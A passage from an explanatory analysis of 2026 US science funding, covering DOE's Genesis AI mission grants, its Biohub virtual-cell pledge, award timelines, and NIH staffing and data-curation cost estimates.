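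DOE kept making ordinary grants in 2026. On March 27 the Department of Energy (2026) announced more than $320 million for 217 university and industry projects, in fields that included nuclear physics. Genesis had therefore not taken the whole grant budget, but it could still have reduced it, since nobody outside DOE knows what the department would have awarded otherwise. Awards to early-career scientists fell from $138 million for 91 people in 2024 to $96 million for 67 people in October 2026, though Genesis may not be the reason.

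In a November interview with Zhang, Gil rejected reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis. A few days later he told Wilkinson that the mission was "limited by funding" and that he was pressing Congress for more. These positions are compatible if he regards Genesis projects as ordinary science done with new tools. BER's July selections give that view some support, since many were on subjects it already studied, such as clouds and microbes, though teams without AI expertise would have found these grants harder to win.

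But the budget figures mostly support the critics' argument. Congress gave the Office of Science at most $160 million more in 2026 than in 2025 and did not provide a separate sum for Genesis. Even if every new dollar had gone to the $293 million call, DOE would have needed another $133 million. It could have covered some of that with money from the 2025 law or by paying for the three-year awards in installments. Either way, as Granted AI fairly points out, DOE can't spend money on Genesis in a flat budget without spending less elsewhere. The size of the shift is less certain. A few percent of the office's research money seems a safer estimate than the 10 percent or more in the early reports, because some Genesis grants pay for work that DOE would have funded anyway.

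The Biohub pledge could have the same effect. If all seven programs shared the $100 million a year in proportion to their budgets, BER would pay about $10 million and most scientists would barely notice. If BER paid alone, it would spend 12 percent of its budget on the pledge, and the plant and microbe researchers who depend on it would lose the most. How DOE divides the cost matters more to biologists than the total, and DOE does not seem to have announced a decision.

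### How the October 8 money moves

The awards that DOE announced the day after the Biohub deal show how it normally gets from a promise to funded research. It published the Genesis call on March 17, took letters of intent for the larger awards until May 1, and named 12 winners on October 8, nearly seven months after the call. The awards total $159 million, or about $13 million per team. Spread evenly over the three years that such awards last, that is $53 million a year, about half of the yearly Biohub pledge. DOE often pays grants in yearly installments that depend on later appropriations, so even these teams may not be sure of funding for their third year.

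If DOE published a call for measurements of human cells in early January 2027 and worked at the same speed, it would name the winners in late July. The winners would then have to sign agreements, hire people and grow cells. Rives expects a first dataset around October 2027, so university teams funded this way would almost certainly be too late to contribute to it. DOE can assign work to its own laboratories faster, without an open competition, which is another reason to expect those laboratories to make most of the early contribution.

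Little of the October 8 money seems to serve the partnership. Most of the projects the Department of Energy described are in physics, energy or computing, including a digital model of a fusion device and microchips for use in space. The two closest to cell biology, on RNA structures and enzyme design, would cost about $26 million over three years, or roughly $9 million a year, if they are of average size. Neither is meant to measure how human cells respond to a change. The RNA project could still be useful for drug design, because RNA folds according to the same physics in crops and people. It would help much less with a virtual cell trained on RNA counts, which measure how much RNA a cell contains, not the RNA's shape.

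Another award funds a project led by Berkeley Lab on AI software that runs particle accelerators. DOE's X-ray sources are also accelerators, so better software could eventually give biologists more beam time, though the benefit would be small and shared with every other user.

The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026) puts the four robotics projects announced the same day at $30 million over three years. With the early-career grants, the day's awards came to

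159 + 96 + 30 = $285 million,

a little over half of what DOE had pledged to the Biohub effort the day before.

DOE may also lack people who can plan the biology. In September 2025 it merged six scientific advisory committees, including BER's, into one for the whole Office of Science. Foster complained that this removed the independent experts who used to help DOE choose between projects. Wright replied that the department gets plenty of advice from its laboratories, universities and companies. That may be true of fusion, which they were discussing, but BER has worked mainly on plants and microbes for two decades. BER would need outside help to decide which human cells to measure first, and Biohub, which has a stake in the answer, is the most obvious adviser.

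### The people NIH would need

NIH's promise requires much less money than DOE's, but it requires skilled people. GEO holds more than 250,000 studies. Suppose a quarter of them include a deliberate change to the cells, the low end of the earlier estimate, and a curator needs one working day to repair each. At 250 working days a year, that is

62,500 ÷ 250 = 250 years of work for one person.

At $150,000 a year per curator, the job would cost about $38 million. If AI agents did most of it and curators spent an hour checking each study, it would take about 31 person-years and cost less than $5 million. NIH could afford either approach if it had the staff and decided to do it.

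NIH has lost staff since 2025. In March 2025, the health department said it would cut about 1,200 NIH jobs, mainly by centralizing purchasing, personnel and communications. Few of those workers curated data, but NIH needs purchasing staff to hire the contractors it relies on heavily to build and run its databases. By June 2025, NIH employees protesting the cuts had counted about 2,100 research grants, worth around $9.5 billion, and $2.6 billion in contracts that NIH had terminated. NIH later restored some of the grants.

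The terminated grants could damage old data as well as new research. If a laboratory closes, the person who knows what dose a sample labeled "treated" received may leave and take the notebook, and a curator who asks later will get no answer. This loss is hard to measure and probably affects a small part of the archives, but NIH can't reverse it by hiring more curators later.

Congress did not order these cuts. It gave NIH about $48.7 billion for fiscal 2026, slightly more than the year before, after the White House had asked to cut the agency's budget by about 40 percent. NIH was slow to spend the money, and Bhattacharya promised House appropriators in the spring that the agency would speed up grant approvals and spend it all by the end of the fiscal year.

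The NIH programs closest to the Biohub effort are shrinking, even though NIH as a whole is not. NIH is offering to coordinate a larger collection while spending less on CFDE, the group with the most relevant experience. It could make up the difference from the $1.2 billion it has linked to the Bio Genesis Mission, but it has not said publicly that it will.

The next evidence may come from a routine NIH spending plan. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and Education*, part of its draft 2027 health bill, would require each agency to submit a spending plan within 45 days of the bill becoming law and to explain any transfers between programs. If NIH intends to pay for curation on this scale, its plan could include an amount for it.
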